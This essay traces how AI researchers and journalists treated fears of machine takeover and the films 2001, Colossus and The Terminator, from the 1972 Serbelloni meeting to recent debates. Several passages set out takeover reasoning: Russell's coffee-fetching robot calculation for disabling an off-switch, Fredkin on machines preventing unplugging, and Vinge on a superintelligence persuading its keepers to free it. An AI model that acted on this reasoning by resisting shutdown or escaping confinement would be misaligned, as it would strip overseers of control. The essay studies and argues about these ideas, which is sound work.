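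The group considered some remedies, such as state control over access to large databases and research on programs that could understand other programs. But the statement they all signed at the end recommended no action. It said that computing was already having increasingly important social consequences and that machine intelligence needed more time to develop.

### Why they put off acting

The participants explained the delay by saying it was too early. Balfour wrote to Michie that he wasn't sure the time was right for such an exercise, and Olson noticed similar doubts in the group. Powell calls this reason disingenuous. She thinks the researchers delayed because they feared for their funding and had politically coloured hopes for what AI would do.

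Her best evidence against the claim of "too early" is that the researchers did speculate, in detail and with dates. That is a good reply to anyone who said it was too early to speculate, but the signed statement implies only that it was too early to act. Someone can list the dangers of a machine that doesn't exist yet without knowing what to do about them.

The evidence that McCarthy said it was "too early to speculate" is weak. Powell attributes the phrase to him and cites the philosopher Margaret Boden, who wrote that McCarthy had refused to attend for that reason. But Powell found in the archives that he did attend, so Boden may also have been wrong about his reason.

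The evidence that funding influenced what researchers said comes mainly from Michie's case. In 1971 he planned a conference about threats to humanity, such as unemployment and military dangers. By early 1972 he knew that a government-backed review of British AI research, written by the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill, was likely to move money away from his kind of work. That February he wrote that Lighthill "should either (1) be for us, or (2) get with it". By the time the group met, it was to discuss benefits as well, and Green's outline gives threats and benefits roughly equal space. Powell cautiously suggests that the threat to Michie's funding influenced this change.

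However, seven of the ten men worked for American or Japanese institutions, and Lighthill had no say over their budgets. Powell points out that American money for basic research was also shrinking, but she doesn't show that this worried anyone at the villa. Michie had the most to lose, yet he was the one who kept pursuing the issue. He asked for £4,000 for a two-year study of the social implications, tried to hold a second conference in 1974, 1975 and 1976, and raised the subject again at a workshop in Leningrad in 1977. Funding probably explains why benefits got onto the agenda better than it explains why nobody acted.

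The other half of Powell's explanation fits McCarthy well. In the speech he prepared for the conference, McCarthy wrote that with AI, people would understand the consequences of different policies "much better than we understand them now". If he believed that, it made sense to wait, because he could expect later machines to help solve the problems they raised. This view may have been far too optimistic, but it wasn't disingenuous.

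Neither explanation depends on films. Powell doesn't mention any in her account of the meeting, and nothing she quotes suggests that the participants feared sounding like science fiction.

### Michie's poll

Michie also sent his questionnaire to 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. He reported the results in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (*Nature*, 1973). About half of those who answered the question about a "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines called the risk "negligible". Most of the rest called it "substantial", and a few called it "overwhelming".

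So about half of the experts who answered thought the risk was more than negligible, four years after *2001* came out and two years after *Colossus*. This is the best evidence from the period that the films had not made takeover unmentionable among researchers. It isn't very precise, though, because Michie didn't define takeover or report how many people skipped the question. If "negligible", "substantial" and "overwhelming" were the only choices, someone who thought the risk was small but real had to understate or overstate it. Michie also didn't ask for reasons, so some who answered "negligible" might have had HAL in mind.

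Most of the article is about how programs search, plan and recognise objects. Near the beginning, Michie mentioned Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which had learned to play far better than Samuel himself. Samuel had insisted in 1960 that a machine is not a genie. Michie thought the program had helped to discredit the cruder versions of the slogan "you only get out what you put in", which had been the usual answer to Wiener and Good.

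At the end he summarised the Serbelloni discussions, without mentioning fiction. He described computer networks that might one day run a city's telephones, sewage, traffic, police, banks and hospitals, and warned that residents could come to depend on systems that nobody fully understood or controlled. He proposed procedures for auditing programs, and software that would teach people how to use intelligent systems.

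### The Lighthill report

According to McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, the head of Britain's Science Research Council asked Lighthill to review AI to help the council decide on funding requests. Lighthill (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence*, said he came to the field as a lay person and spent two months on the review.

He divided the research into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines that read print or assemble products. Category C was using computers to model the brain and nervous system. Category B fell between them and involved building robots that imitate human abilities without doing a useful job. He thought that A and C had produced some respectable results, though fewer than people had hoped for, and that B had largely failed.

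His main explanation was the "combinatorial explosion". When a program solves problems by trying combinations of facts or moves, the number of combinations grows explosively as its store of knowledge grows. A method that works on a table of toy blocks can therefore become unworkable in a larger world, even on a much faster computer. Programs did well only when people had given them a great deal of knowledge about one narrow subject. After some 25 years of work, the best chess programs played at the level of English county club players, and masters still beat them easily. A general-purpose program that could solve problems as people do seemed to him "as remote as ever".

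Lighthill also quoted predictions from letters that "able and respected scientists" had sent him. One thought that an all-purpose intelligence with a human-scale store of knowledge was possible in the 1980s, and another expected machine intelligence to exceed human intelligence by 2000. Even if Darrach distorted Minsky's words, other scientists were privately making forecasts nearly as bold.

The Lighthill report doesn't discuss takeover, but it does discuss fiction. Lighthill suggested that researchers liked building robots partly because the idea had long gripped the human imagination, from medieval tales of the homunculus through *Frankenstein* to modern science fiction. He asked how far scientists should feel obliged to "minister to the public's general penchant for robots". This comes fairly close to dismissing an idea because of its association with fiction, but he was criticizing the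 hope of building intelligent machines, not the fear of them. He also didn't rely on this argument, and spent far more of the report on what the programs could do.

The council published Lighthill's review in 1973, with comments from Michie and three other scientists, as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). That June the BBC filmed a debate about it at the Royal Institution in London, with Lighthill on one side and professors Michie, McCarthy and Gregory also taking part, according to AIAI's *BBC TV* (2017), a University of Edinburgh page. The programme listing, *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*, mentions the old prediction that robots would outstrip people by the year 2000. It says that science fiction still features humanoid robots, but follows this with the question, "as a scientific proposition, are these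 dreams fading?"

The word "dreams" appears here too. Viewers were asked whether anyone could build such a machine, not whether it would be safe. In his notes for the debate, *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), McCarthy planned to answer that AI is the study of intellectual mechanisms apart from any application and from how brains work, and that Lighthill hadn't considered this possibility.

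### Who created the image of the thinking machine

The researchers were partly responsible for the computer's public image. Martin thought journalists had turned the computer into an awesome thinking machine and computer scientists had tried to correct them. Natale and Ballatore (2017) disagreed in *Imagining the thinking machine*. They examined *Scientific American* and *New Scientist*, two magazines in which scientists wrote for a wide but technically minded readership, from the 1950s to 1975. They chose about 100 articles from each for close reading, out of about 1,240 in *Scientific American* and 600 in *New Scientist*.

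Writers borrowed words from human and animal life to describe machines. In 1955 the mathematician John Kemeny wrote in *Scientific American* that one could conceive of a mechanical counterpart for every human activity. In 1971 *New Scientist* ran a report about a robot with a sense of touch under the headline "Japanese Robot Has Real Feeling".

Writers also responded to computers' present weaknesses by predicting future success. One predicted in 1964 that within twenty years a single computer would control traffic in the busier parts of cities. Writers argued constantly about whether a thinking machine was possible. In 1951 the physicist Louis Ridenour calculated that a vacuum-tube machine as complex as the brain would need a skyscraper to house it and the power of Niagara to run it. Natale and Ballatore compare these arguments to disputes about the paranormal, in which sceptics help keep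 a subject in the public eye.

Natale and Ballatore's examples clearly show that scientists helped create the image. The examples are less useful for judging who contributed more, because Natale and Ballatore don't count how often each habit appears or compare the magazines with newspapers or films. Still, anyone who saw *2001* in 1968 could already have read a scientist's claim that machines might match every human activity. Researchers had been promoting that idea for years, and Kubrick added a machine that kills.

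### From Weizenbaum to Vinge

Weizenbaum was the best-known critic inside the field in the later 1970s. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he called his colleagues the "artificial intelligentsia" and accused them of failing to question their effect on humanity. Michie, who had given an earlier paper of Weizenbaum's to the Serbelloni group, later complained of his "demagogy". They disagreed mainly about how far people should trust science and computers with human problems, and only indirectly about whether machines would seize control.

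McCorduck interviewed many of the field's founders for her history *Machines Who Think* (1979). In it, Fredkin argues that people could not rely on pulling the plug, because a machine so much smarter than them could make sure that nobody pulled it, whatever its motives. Darrach's article had lacked this part of the argument, which is close to instrumental convergence and came nearly three decades before Omohundro's paper.

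Some researchers expected machines to replace people and didn't especially mind. Ross Quillian, an expert on computer memory, told Darrach in 1970 that he hoped people and machines could work together. If he had to choose sides, he said, "My loyalties go to intelligent life, no matter in what medium it may arise." One of Lighthill's correspondents described AI as another step in evolution. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that intelligent machines would supersede human life by 2040, and he looked forward to it.

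In March 1993 the science fiction author Vernor Vinge predicted at a symposium sponsored by NASA that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Good had hoped for a docile machine, but Vinge argued that a machine with superhuman intelligence would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. He doubted that anyone could keep it confined, because a mind that thought much faster than its keepers could give them helpful advice that would also set it free.

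Vinge openly connected the idea with fiction. He suggested that science fiction writers had felt its effect first, because they found it so hard to write about the future after superhuman minds emerged. His career as a science fiction writer could have made him easy to dismiss, but he still got a hearing at a NASA event.

Researchers were also friendly toward science fiction. Minsky wrote a novel, *The Turing Option*, with the science fiction author Harry Harrison. In a note to some unused chapters, Minsky (1992) said that they dealt with how to keep a robot or a person from going insane, a problem Asimov had also explored. The following spring he joined a discussion for the magazine *Science Fiction Age*, whose editor, Edelman, described the participants as "author-scientists". His involvement strongly suggests that he did not consider fiction an embarrassment to his field.

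*HAL's Legacy* (1997), Stork's edited collection, is the clearest case of researchers writing about one of the four films. Most of its chapters compare HAL's abilities, including speech, vision and chess, with those of real machines. The philosopher Daniel Dennett asked who is to blame when HAL kills, and took seriously the idea that a sufficiently sophisticated machine could itself be responsible. The contributors treated HAL largely as a standard that computers had not yet reached. A reader could take some comfort from that, since such limited machines were unlikely to take over, but the comfort would rest on the state of computers in 1997 rather than on HAL being fictional.

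### Rival explanations

There is thus no known case from these years of a prominent AI researcher dismissing the idea of machine takeover because it resembled one of the four films. It may still have happened, since much of the evidence predates *WarGames* and *The Terminator*, and people often say things in conversation that they wouldn't publish. But without a known case, other explanations for the lack of concern have better support.

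The most convincing explanation is that the machines were weak. The first step of the takeover argument requires a superintelligence, and in 1970 the best-known robot in America was pushing blocks off platforms. Lighthill could explain why a general-purpose machine looked remote without referring to science fiction.

Failed forecasts also made the warnings easier to dismiss. The latest date that Darrach attributed to Minsky was 1978, which was also Good's guess for an intelligence explosion, and neither forecast came true. By 1993, colleagues were advising Horgan not to ask Minsky too bluntly about AI's "falling fortunes". Good could have been right about the explosion and wrong about the year. But the public had heard the promise and the danger from the same people, sometimes in the same interview, so it was natural to discount both.

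The effect of funding is harder to judge. Lighthill's report had serious consequences for Michie's research money, and a scientist defending a budget has a reason to avoid telling officials that the work might end in disaster. But he also has a reason to exaggerate how powerful his machines will soon be, which makes the danger seem closer. Minsky told Darrach that he had warned the Pentagon "again and again" that the field was getting into dangerous country, although the Pentagon was paying for most of the field's research.

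The films may have made some researchers keep quiet about takeover for fear of sounding like screenwriters, but these texts could not show that. Michie's poll is evidence against this for 1972, since about half of the respondents were willing to call the risk more than negligible. However, ticking a box on a colleague's form may have been easier than raising the subject in print.

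## How have researchers used the films as an argument against takeover concern?

Since about 2009, AI researchers who reject takeover concern have often brought up films, which researchers of Lighthill's generation rarely did. Some treat takeover's resemblance to a film plot as a reason not to believe in it. Others argue that films have trained people to find takeover plausible, so the public's fear is weak evidence of a real danger. Still others mention a film only to introduce an objection that doesn't depend on films, such as the claim that a machine would have no reason to want power.

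One article may contain all three arguments, and a good reply to one of them can leave the others untouched.

### The AAAI panel, 2008–09

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI's published terms of reference for the panel were to address the "myths and potential realities" of people's anxieties about the subject. The 25 participants listed on AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* included Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Margaret Boden. They corresponded for several months, and in February 2009 most met at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had discussed the risks of recombinant DNA in 1975.

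*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reports that one subgroup examined lay people's concerns, which science fiction had popularised for decades. The panel's chairs wrote that "popular novels and movies" about robots escaping control had fuelled the fear of intelligent machines. The panel was sceptical of "the radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors". It also doubted that an intelligence explosion or a large-scale loss of control would happen, and suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were.

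The chairs name none of the four films in their report and say little about why the experts felt so comfortable. The closest they come to giving a reason is to remark that AI scientists themselves found the pace of progress somewhat disappointing, which is a decent reason not to expect a takeover soon. But they attribute the idea of a takeover to futurists and novelists, without mentioning that Turing, Wiener and Good had raised it.

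The panel still took part of the subject seriously. Its members agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable. Some also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that technical work could establish how likely one was.

Bart Selman, the other chair, recalled in *Intelligence Explosion*, his slides for a talk, that the warnings had come from outside AI and that the panel had found them "too alarmist" in 2009. By 2014, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work. This is one man's impression of his colleagues, but it counts against the idea that films had kept them from worrying, because machine perception had improved over those five years and the films had not changed.

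### Winfield and Brooks, 2014

Warnings about AI became much more prominent in 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book-length version of the takeover argument, and Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk voiced similar fears. This time, some roboticists mentioned the films by name in their replies.

The British roboticist Alan Winfield published *Artificial intelligence will not turn into a Frankenstein's monster* (Winfield, 2014) in the *Guardian* that August. A summary of the article on the website Robohub compares the machines that "doomsayers" expect to "Terminator's Skynet" and adds, "They're wrong." *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a survey of sceptical arguments, cites the article for a much milder position, that people should be cautious and prepared without being obsessive. Taken alone, the summary sounds as if it dismisses the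 concern by associating it with the film.

In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (November 2014), Rodney Brooks, whose former company iRobot makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, told readers to relax. He wrote that the fear of machine takeover was not new, because people had seen it in films such as *2001*, *Colossus* and *I, Robot* (2004). In all of them, he said, a computer decided that humans couldn't be trusted to run things and started murdering them. This loose summary fits Colossus better than HAL, the computer in *2001*, which starts killing only after two astronauts discuss disconnecting it.

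Brooks spent most of the essay on the limits of machines, so he did more than dismiss the fear by associating it with films. He argued that deep learning, the technique behind most recent progress, could sort pictures of cats from others without knowing what a cat is, and that it gave a machine no goals or wants. A Roomba finds its way around furniture and circles any spot where it detects dirt, but it doesn't know that people or houses exist. To be evil towards humans, a machine would need intentions, a direct understanding of the world, a way to outmanoeuvre people physically, and enough insight into them to outwit them. Brooks wrote that with spectacular luck AI might have "the intentionality of a lizard" in 30 years, but he thought a machine with all these abilities was most likely centuries away.

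This objection doesn't depend on films, but the films seem to have influenced which danger Brooks argued against. He wrote about malevolent AI, but a machine can do harm without malevolence, as Wiener's bottle factory does when it ruins its owner with no awareness of him. Part of Brooks's case still applies to such a machine, since any machine would need to outwit people before it could take control from them.

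Brooks's estimate of centuries is weaker because, by his own reasoning, it is also a guess. He cited a review of 95 predictions about human-level AI made since 1950, in which experts and non-experts gave similar dates, often 15 to 25 years ahead. He reasonably concluded that no one knows and everyone is guessing.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on preventing AI disasters, replied in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015). It praised Brooks for dispelling myths about current AI but complained that the argument over Bostrom's book had become a dispute about what people associate with the word "AI". People who think of science fiction may picture AI researchers as mad scientists, while those who spend the day testing software that finds edges in images may picture Bostrom and Hawking as naive technophobes. MIRI had taken a side in this dispute,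 but its criticism applies to both sides.

### What a resemblance to fiction proves

Resemblance to a film doesn't show whether a claim is true. *The Terminator* contains a nuclear war, which could happen, and a soldier who travels back in time and fathers his own commander, which almost certainly couldn't. Telling the two apart requires some knowledge of missiles and physics, and judging takeover concern likewise requires examining its premises.

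In a 2014 newspaper article, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell warned that it would be a mistake to dismiss highly intelligent machines as mere science fiction. They began with *Transcendence*, a new Hollywood film about superintelligence. Their warning is sound, but it only removes one bad reason for thinking such machines aren't dangerous, and doesn't show that they are.

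People who fear a machine takeover can also reason badly from films. In 2007 Yudkowsky called this mistake "generalizing from fictional evidence", which means treating events in a story as examples of what really happens. Screenwriters choose events because they are exciting, so a film isn't a sample of likely futures. Someone who cites Skynet as a reason to expect machines to rebel is making this mistake, and so is someone who feels safe because the heroes usually win.

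Dismissing a claim because it resembles a film has some merit as a rule of thumb. Nobody has time to investigate every alarming claim, and many things that people have seen only in films will never happen. A reader with little time might reasonably skip an article that sounds like a film plot. But a panel of experts doesn't have that excuse, because other people rely on it to investigate such claims.

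### Eden's complaint

Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, argued that critics often made a related mistake by attacking film plots instead of the hypotheses that scientists and philosophers had published. Amnon Eden belonged to the Sapience Project, a London think tank, and wrote about the "singularity", a break in human history brought about by accelerating progress and superintelligence. He thought films and television had tied this word to armies of hostile robots. Careful writers on the subject nearly all rejected the robot uprising, he wrote, and worried instead that machines would be indifferent to people. People keep pigs in cramped cages because they like bacon, not because they want to enslave pigs, and hunters wiped out the sea mink without setting out to exterminate it.

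Eden based this on almost a decade of study, including conference sessions in 2009 and 2010 and a 2013 book of essays in which critics answered each author. That gave him a good view of the dispute, but he didn't count how many critics had attacked film plots. He accused some of them of attributing those plots to writers who had disowned them. His two examples, from the *Guardian* and the technology site *Ars Technica*, are press articles, so they are better evidence about journalists than about researchers.

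Eden was also on one side of the dispute. He described the arguments he was answering as "false and unfounded", warned against leaving a gap in policy, and sat on the think tank's board with Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. But his views weren't extreme. He considered the risk of AI essentially like that of any powerful technology, and he thought one critic, the physicist Eric Chaisson, had made a powerful counterargument. He also admitted that scientists and philosophers, including Hawking and his co-authors, had used films to explain what they meant by a singularity, so any critics who confused the films with the hypotheses were not solely to blame.

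Brooks's essay only partly supports Eden's complaint. Brooks argued against fears of malevolent machines, while Bostrom was writing about indifferent ones. But Brooks also doubted that machines understand anything, and this was a reply to Bostrom as well as to Hollywood.

### Stanford's report on AI in 2030

Other researchers worried more about the films' effect on the public. In *Nature* in 2015, the roboticist Sabine Hauert wrote that she and her colleagues spent dinner parties explaining that they weren't evil. The World Economic Forum's *Should we be concerned about the safety of AI and robotics?* (2015), which quotes her, blames Hollywood for worsening public fears with a "continuing epidemic" of screenplays hostile to robots.

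The most authoritative version of this argument came the next year from Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which commissions a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. Seventeen people wrote its first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016). Their overview begins by describing the frightening portrayals of AI that "dominate films and novels, and shape the popular imagination" as fictional. "Unlike in the movies", they wrote, no race of superhuman robots is on the horizon, and one is probably not even possible.

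This is the closest that any of these expert bodies came to dismissal by association. The overview gives no argument for "probably not even possible", which is a very strong claim. Even if machines are very unlikely to reach human level within 15 years, that has little to do with whether they could ever surpass it. The report's executive summary is more careful. It says only that the panel found no cause for concern that AI is an "imminent" threat, and that nobody had developed machines with self-sustaining long-term goals or was likely to in the near future. That is a factual claim about machines, and its relevance doesn't depend on films like *The Terminator*.

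The 2009 and 2016 panels weren't independent. Five of the 2016 panel's 17 members, including its chair, Peter Stone, had taken part in the 2009 AAAI study, as had four of the seven people on the committee that oversaw the panel. Brooks was also a member of the 2016 panel. The panel also had a practical reason to be reassuring. It warned that if society approached AI mainly with fear and suspicion, this might slow the technology down or drive it underground, and so impede work on making it safe.

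Ten years later, AI100's third report had a different tone. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) describes it as finding that AI has outpaced both expectations and governance.

### If films planted the fear

If Hauert and the AI100 panel were right about the public, widespread fear would be weak evidence of danger. Suppose films frighten people so effectively that 60% of filmgoers would fear takeover whether or not the danger were real. Learning that a filmgoer is afraid would then multiply the odds that the danger is real by 60/60, or 1, which leaves them unchanged.

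The films aren't evidence against takeover either, and sceptics can go wrong by treating them as if they were. Showing that a belief has a bad source removes one reason for holding it, but doesn't show that the belief is false. Someone who fears takeover only because of *The Terminator* should start again from the premises of the argument, but someone whose fear already rests on those premises has no reason to revise it.

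The AI100 panel assumed, without offering evidence, that films make people more afraid of machine takeover. A person who has seen a dozen machine uprisings at the cinema might find a real one easier to believe in, but might instead dismiss the whole idea as entertainment.

Jerry Kaplan, who taught at Stanford, began *AI's PR Problem* (2017) with HBO's *Westworld*, a series in which artificial hosts rise up against their creators, but he put much of the blame for people's fears on the name "artificial intelligence". He thought people would worry less if researchers had called the subject something duller, such as "anthropic computing". He wrote that the robots aren't coming for us "because there is no 'they'", meaning that machines are not people and show no persuasive sign of becoming sentient. This answers the fear of resentful machines, but a machine built to make paperclips could be dangerous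 without being sentient or resenting anyone.

### Brooks and the "Hollywood scenario"

Brooks returned to the subject in October 2017 with *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, published in MIT Technology Review. One of the seven sins was "Hollywood scenarios". He now objected to the films' settings, rather than to their being fictional or frightening. Many science fiction films, he noted, show the world exactly as it is today except for one new thing. He thought that people who predict disaster from AI make the same mistake by adding a superintelligence to the present world and leaving everything else unchanged. He argued that such a machine would arrive after a long series of lesser ones, and that by then people would have changed the world and gained plenty of experience.

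Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they predict the future* (2017) calls this fault "insufficiently weird thinking" and describes the scenario Brooks disliked as a "big-bang" takeover that catches everyone unprepared.

This argument is the sceptics' most interesting use of the films because it identifies a specific error that films encourage. A two-hour film doesn't have time to introduce forty years of intermediate machines. In *Colossus*, for example, Forbin switches on one enormous computer, and nobody seems to have had trouble with a smaller one before.

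But whether forecasters make this error depends on how quickly machines would improve. Good and Vinge expected a sudden change because they thought machines would design their successors. If they were right, people might have little time to learn from the intermediate machines. Brooks needed to show they were wrong, which he can't do by pointing out that films also contain sudden changes.

Gradual change might not be safe, either. In the 1970s, Minsky and Michie worried that people would slowly come to depend on systems they couldn't unplug, a danger that people could watch approaching for decades. Brooks's claim that people will see existential risks coming is still repeated, for example in Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023). Both sides can cite the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face. It was a warning far short of a takeover, but OpenAI traced it to its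 own agents only about a week later.

### Zador and LeCun on the will to power

The best-known article of this kind is *Don't Fear the Terminator*, which the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun published in Scientific American in 2019. They used HAL and Skynet as examples of what they called almost a natural law of science fiction, that any sufficiently intelligent computer will do whatever it must to survive.

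Zador and LeCun objected that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal, but it doesn't determine the goal. Humans want to survive and to dominate because they descend from primates for whom these drives led to more offspring. AI systems haven't been through natural selection, so they have no survival instinct unless somebody gives them one. To show that intelligence doesn't require dominance, Zador and LeCun cited orangutans, which are intelligent but mostly solitary, and female Asian elephants, which live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies. They concluded that even in the worst case, robots would remain under human command.

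Zador and LeCun's argument barely depends on the films, since every step would remain without HAL and Skynet. It would therefore be unfair to accuse them of dismissing takeover concern by associating it with science fiction, despite their title, "Don't Fear the Terminator." The argument is also a rather good reply to people who imagine that AI would seek power as an ambitious ape does.

Stuart Russell answered LeCun with instrumental convergence. His usual example is a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. The robot has no instincts, but it has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it couldn't fetch the coffee if it were off.

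Suppose someone will switch the robot off on the way with probability *p*. If the robot leaves the switch alone, it succeeds with probability 1 − *p*. If it can disable the switch first without hurting its chances in any other way, it succeeds with probability 1. A robot whose only goal is to get the coffee will therefore disable the switch whenever *p* is greater than zero. Zador and LeCun's own definition of intelligence, as skill in pursuing a goal, is enough for this result.

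LeCun's side can use the same calculation to reply. If designers gave the robot a penalty, *c*, for tampering with the switch, it would leave the switch alone as long as *c* was larger than *p*. This is easy for one robot and one switch, but a much more capable machine might find ways to avoid shutdown that its designers hadn't thought of and so hadn't penalised. Russell and LeCun therefore disagree mainly about how hard it is to specify safe goals, as Omohundro and his critics did.

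Russell considered it a common error to think that leaving out the instinct for self-preservation is enough to make AI safe. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) reports that his list of flawed suggestions included "Just don't put in 'human' goals like self-preservation".

Even one of Zador and LeCun's animal examples can support Russell's side. They wrote that male elephants fight for dominance because only the strongest are able to mate, which makes dominance a means to an end. A machine lacks the elephant's instincts, but if dominance is useful for reaching a goal, a clever enough machine might discover that by reasoning.

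Zador and LeCun also relied on fiction. Right after arguing that intelligence can serve whatever goals people choose, they quoted the first of Asimov's laws for his fictional robots. A story about robots with a safe goal is no better as evidence than one about robots with a dangerous goal.

### How common the film argument is

These prominent cases are a poor guide to how often people use the argument. A few surveys of the dispute help a little.

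Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who argues that the risk is serious, collected both the insults and the arguments of sceptics in his 2021 survey. He quotes more than two dozen dismissive labels, including "alarmism", "luddite", "technopanic", "Terminator-like fantasies" and "a Frankenstein complex". He also classifies about 35 objections, such as that superintelligence is impossible, that it is too far off, or that people can always turn a machine off. None of the headings in his classification mentions films, and the closest is "Anti-Media Bias". This suggests that sceptics use films more as a label than as a reason. But Yampolskiy, who likens some sceptics to people who deny climate change, may not have chosen a typical set of insults.

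He also blamed the films for misplaced confidence on both sides. He complained that anyone who has seen *The Terminator* seems to feel qualified to join the discussion.

In their later survey, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy mention sceptics who say that "sci-fi-like horrors" are far off and that no clear path leads to them from current tools. Here too, the reference to science fiction accompanies an argument about timing. The reasons the survey takes from interviews with AI researchers are technical. Michael Littman compared designing safeguards for superintelligence now to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. Rohin Shah gave a 90% chance that things would go well by default, partly because he expected gradual progress to leave people time to solve problems. A handful of quotations can't show how common such reasoning is, but neither of these arguments relies on the films.

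The largest body of evidence comes from *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), a revised version of a study that first appeared in December 2025. The study used several language models to extract arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many leading AI researchers. The models broke each argument into premises and sorted them into definitions, current facts, forecasts, causal beliefs and value judgements. Two people checked the results for a sample of 30 speakers.

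The corpus contained 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. Koçak and colleagues compared each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one by a different speaker, and judged 82% of the 9,182 pairs to be contradictory. The speakers disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what causes what, and seldom about current facts.

Two of the guests, LeCun and Yampolskiy, made arguments about catastrophic risk that do not depend on films. LeCun argued that the risks were overstated, partly because everyone would have an AI assistant that could block manipulative AIs much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also expected breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. Yampolskiy replied, in effect, that permanent control would require flawless software forever and that there might be no second chance.

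This is fairly good evidence that sceptics have other arguments when they have time to give them. It is weaker evidence about how often they mention films. The five categories don't include references to fiction, so a remark about *The Terminator* would count as a premise only if it also asserted something. The software filled in unstated premises for 76% of the conclusions in the corpus, on the assumption that speakers mean to be coherent, so it may have turned some jokes into arguments. A guest on a long podcast also has to say more than "that's just science fiction", but the same person might say only that at a dinner party.

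## How have journalists used the films?

Journalists have often saved space by mentioning a film that readers already know, usually *The Terminator*. Some put a picture of a film robot above a story because AI is hard to photograph. Some use the films to make people who worry about AI look silly, while others use them to explain a danger that they want readers to take seriously. A single article can do all three, so a mention of *The Terminator* doesn't by itself show that a journalist was dismissing concern about a takeover.

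### From 1968 to 2009

When *2001* and *Colossus* came out, newspapers had little AI news to compare them with. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched abstracts of *New York Times* articles from 1956 to 1986. Only 40 abstracts mentioned AI, the earliest in 1977, while 247 mentioned robots. In the 1950s the robots were most often missiles, and in the 1960s and 1970s the abstracts were mainly about space, as in "a ten-pound robot was shot into orbit today." An abstract leaves out most of an article, so reporters may have mentioned HAL more often than this suggests. Magazines sometimes gave AI more room, as *Life* did in 1970.

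For 1986 to 2016, Fast and Horvitz could search the full text of more than 3 million articles. They picked out over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot" and paid three online workers to judge each one for relevance, optimism, and specific hopes and fears. They also identified the newspaper's subject keywords most closely associated with AI. "Science fiction" appeared alongside AI in every period, most strongly in the early 1990s. *Terminator 2*, released in 1991, may have contributed, but a keyword doesn't show whether the writer was reviewing a film, mocking a scientist or explaining a risk.

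One fear on Fast and Horvitz's list was that people would lose control of powerful AI, and their example was "Skynet or 'Ex Machina' scenarios". The share of AI articles expressing this fear more than tripled after the 1980s, but there were only 231 mentions in 30 years. Fast and Horvitz counted a fear as present if at least one of the three workers saw it. When they checked this rule on military uses of AI, about a fifth of the positive results were wrong. They also searched the whole newspaper, so a review of a Terminator film might count as an article about losing control.

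Reporters could raise the fear without a film. A 2009 *New York Times* article, which Fast and Horvitz quote, described computer scientists "impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI who were debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. These were evidently the members of Horvitz's AAAI panel, and the article made them sound much more worried than their own report did.

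### The Cambridge centre, 2012

The best-documented burst of film references came in November 2012. The philosopher Huw Price, the cosmologist Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, were planning a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University to study AI and other threats to human survival. The university's press release began with I. J. Good writing his 1965 paper on the ultraintelligent machine, but many reporters referred to the Terminator instead.

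All three uses appear in the BBC's *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied*. A picture of the film's robot is at the top of the page. The text mentions "far-fetched fantasy" and describes Skynet, but it also reports the researchers' view that dismissing the concern would be "dangerous". It quotes Price's warning about "machines that are not malicious, but machines whose interests don't include us", which clearly describes indifference rather than malevolence. The article ends with a joke that the centre will launch next year, "survival of the human race permitting".

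Other writers mocked the centre more openly. The Next Web's *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots* (2012) said the researchers planned "(believe it or not)" to study a robot takeover, "Terminator style". The Indian Panorama's *Cambridge to study risks posed by robots*, which drew on the *Daily Mail*, called the centre's subject "terminator studies". Harper's *The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk warned* reported in one deadpan sentence that the centre had cautioned humanity against complacency about a robot uprising.

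An English professor who studies superheroes went further in *The Terminator Time Travels to Cambridge University to Study Nietzsche*, an open letter to the centre in The Hooded Utilitarian. The letter begins by remarking that few people are willing to look sillier than its writer, and adds that "it's you, not me, taking James Cameron's robot holocaust seriously". The founders were taking Good's machine seriously, not Cameron's, so this comes close to dismissing them by association.

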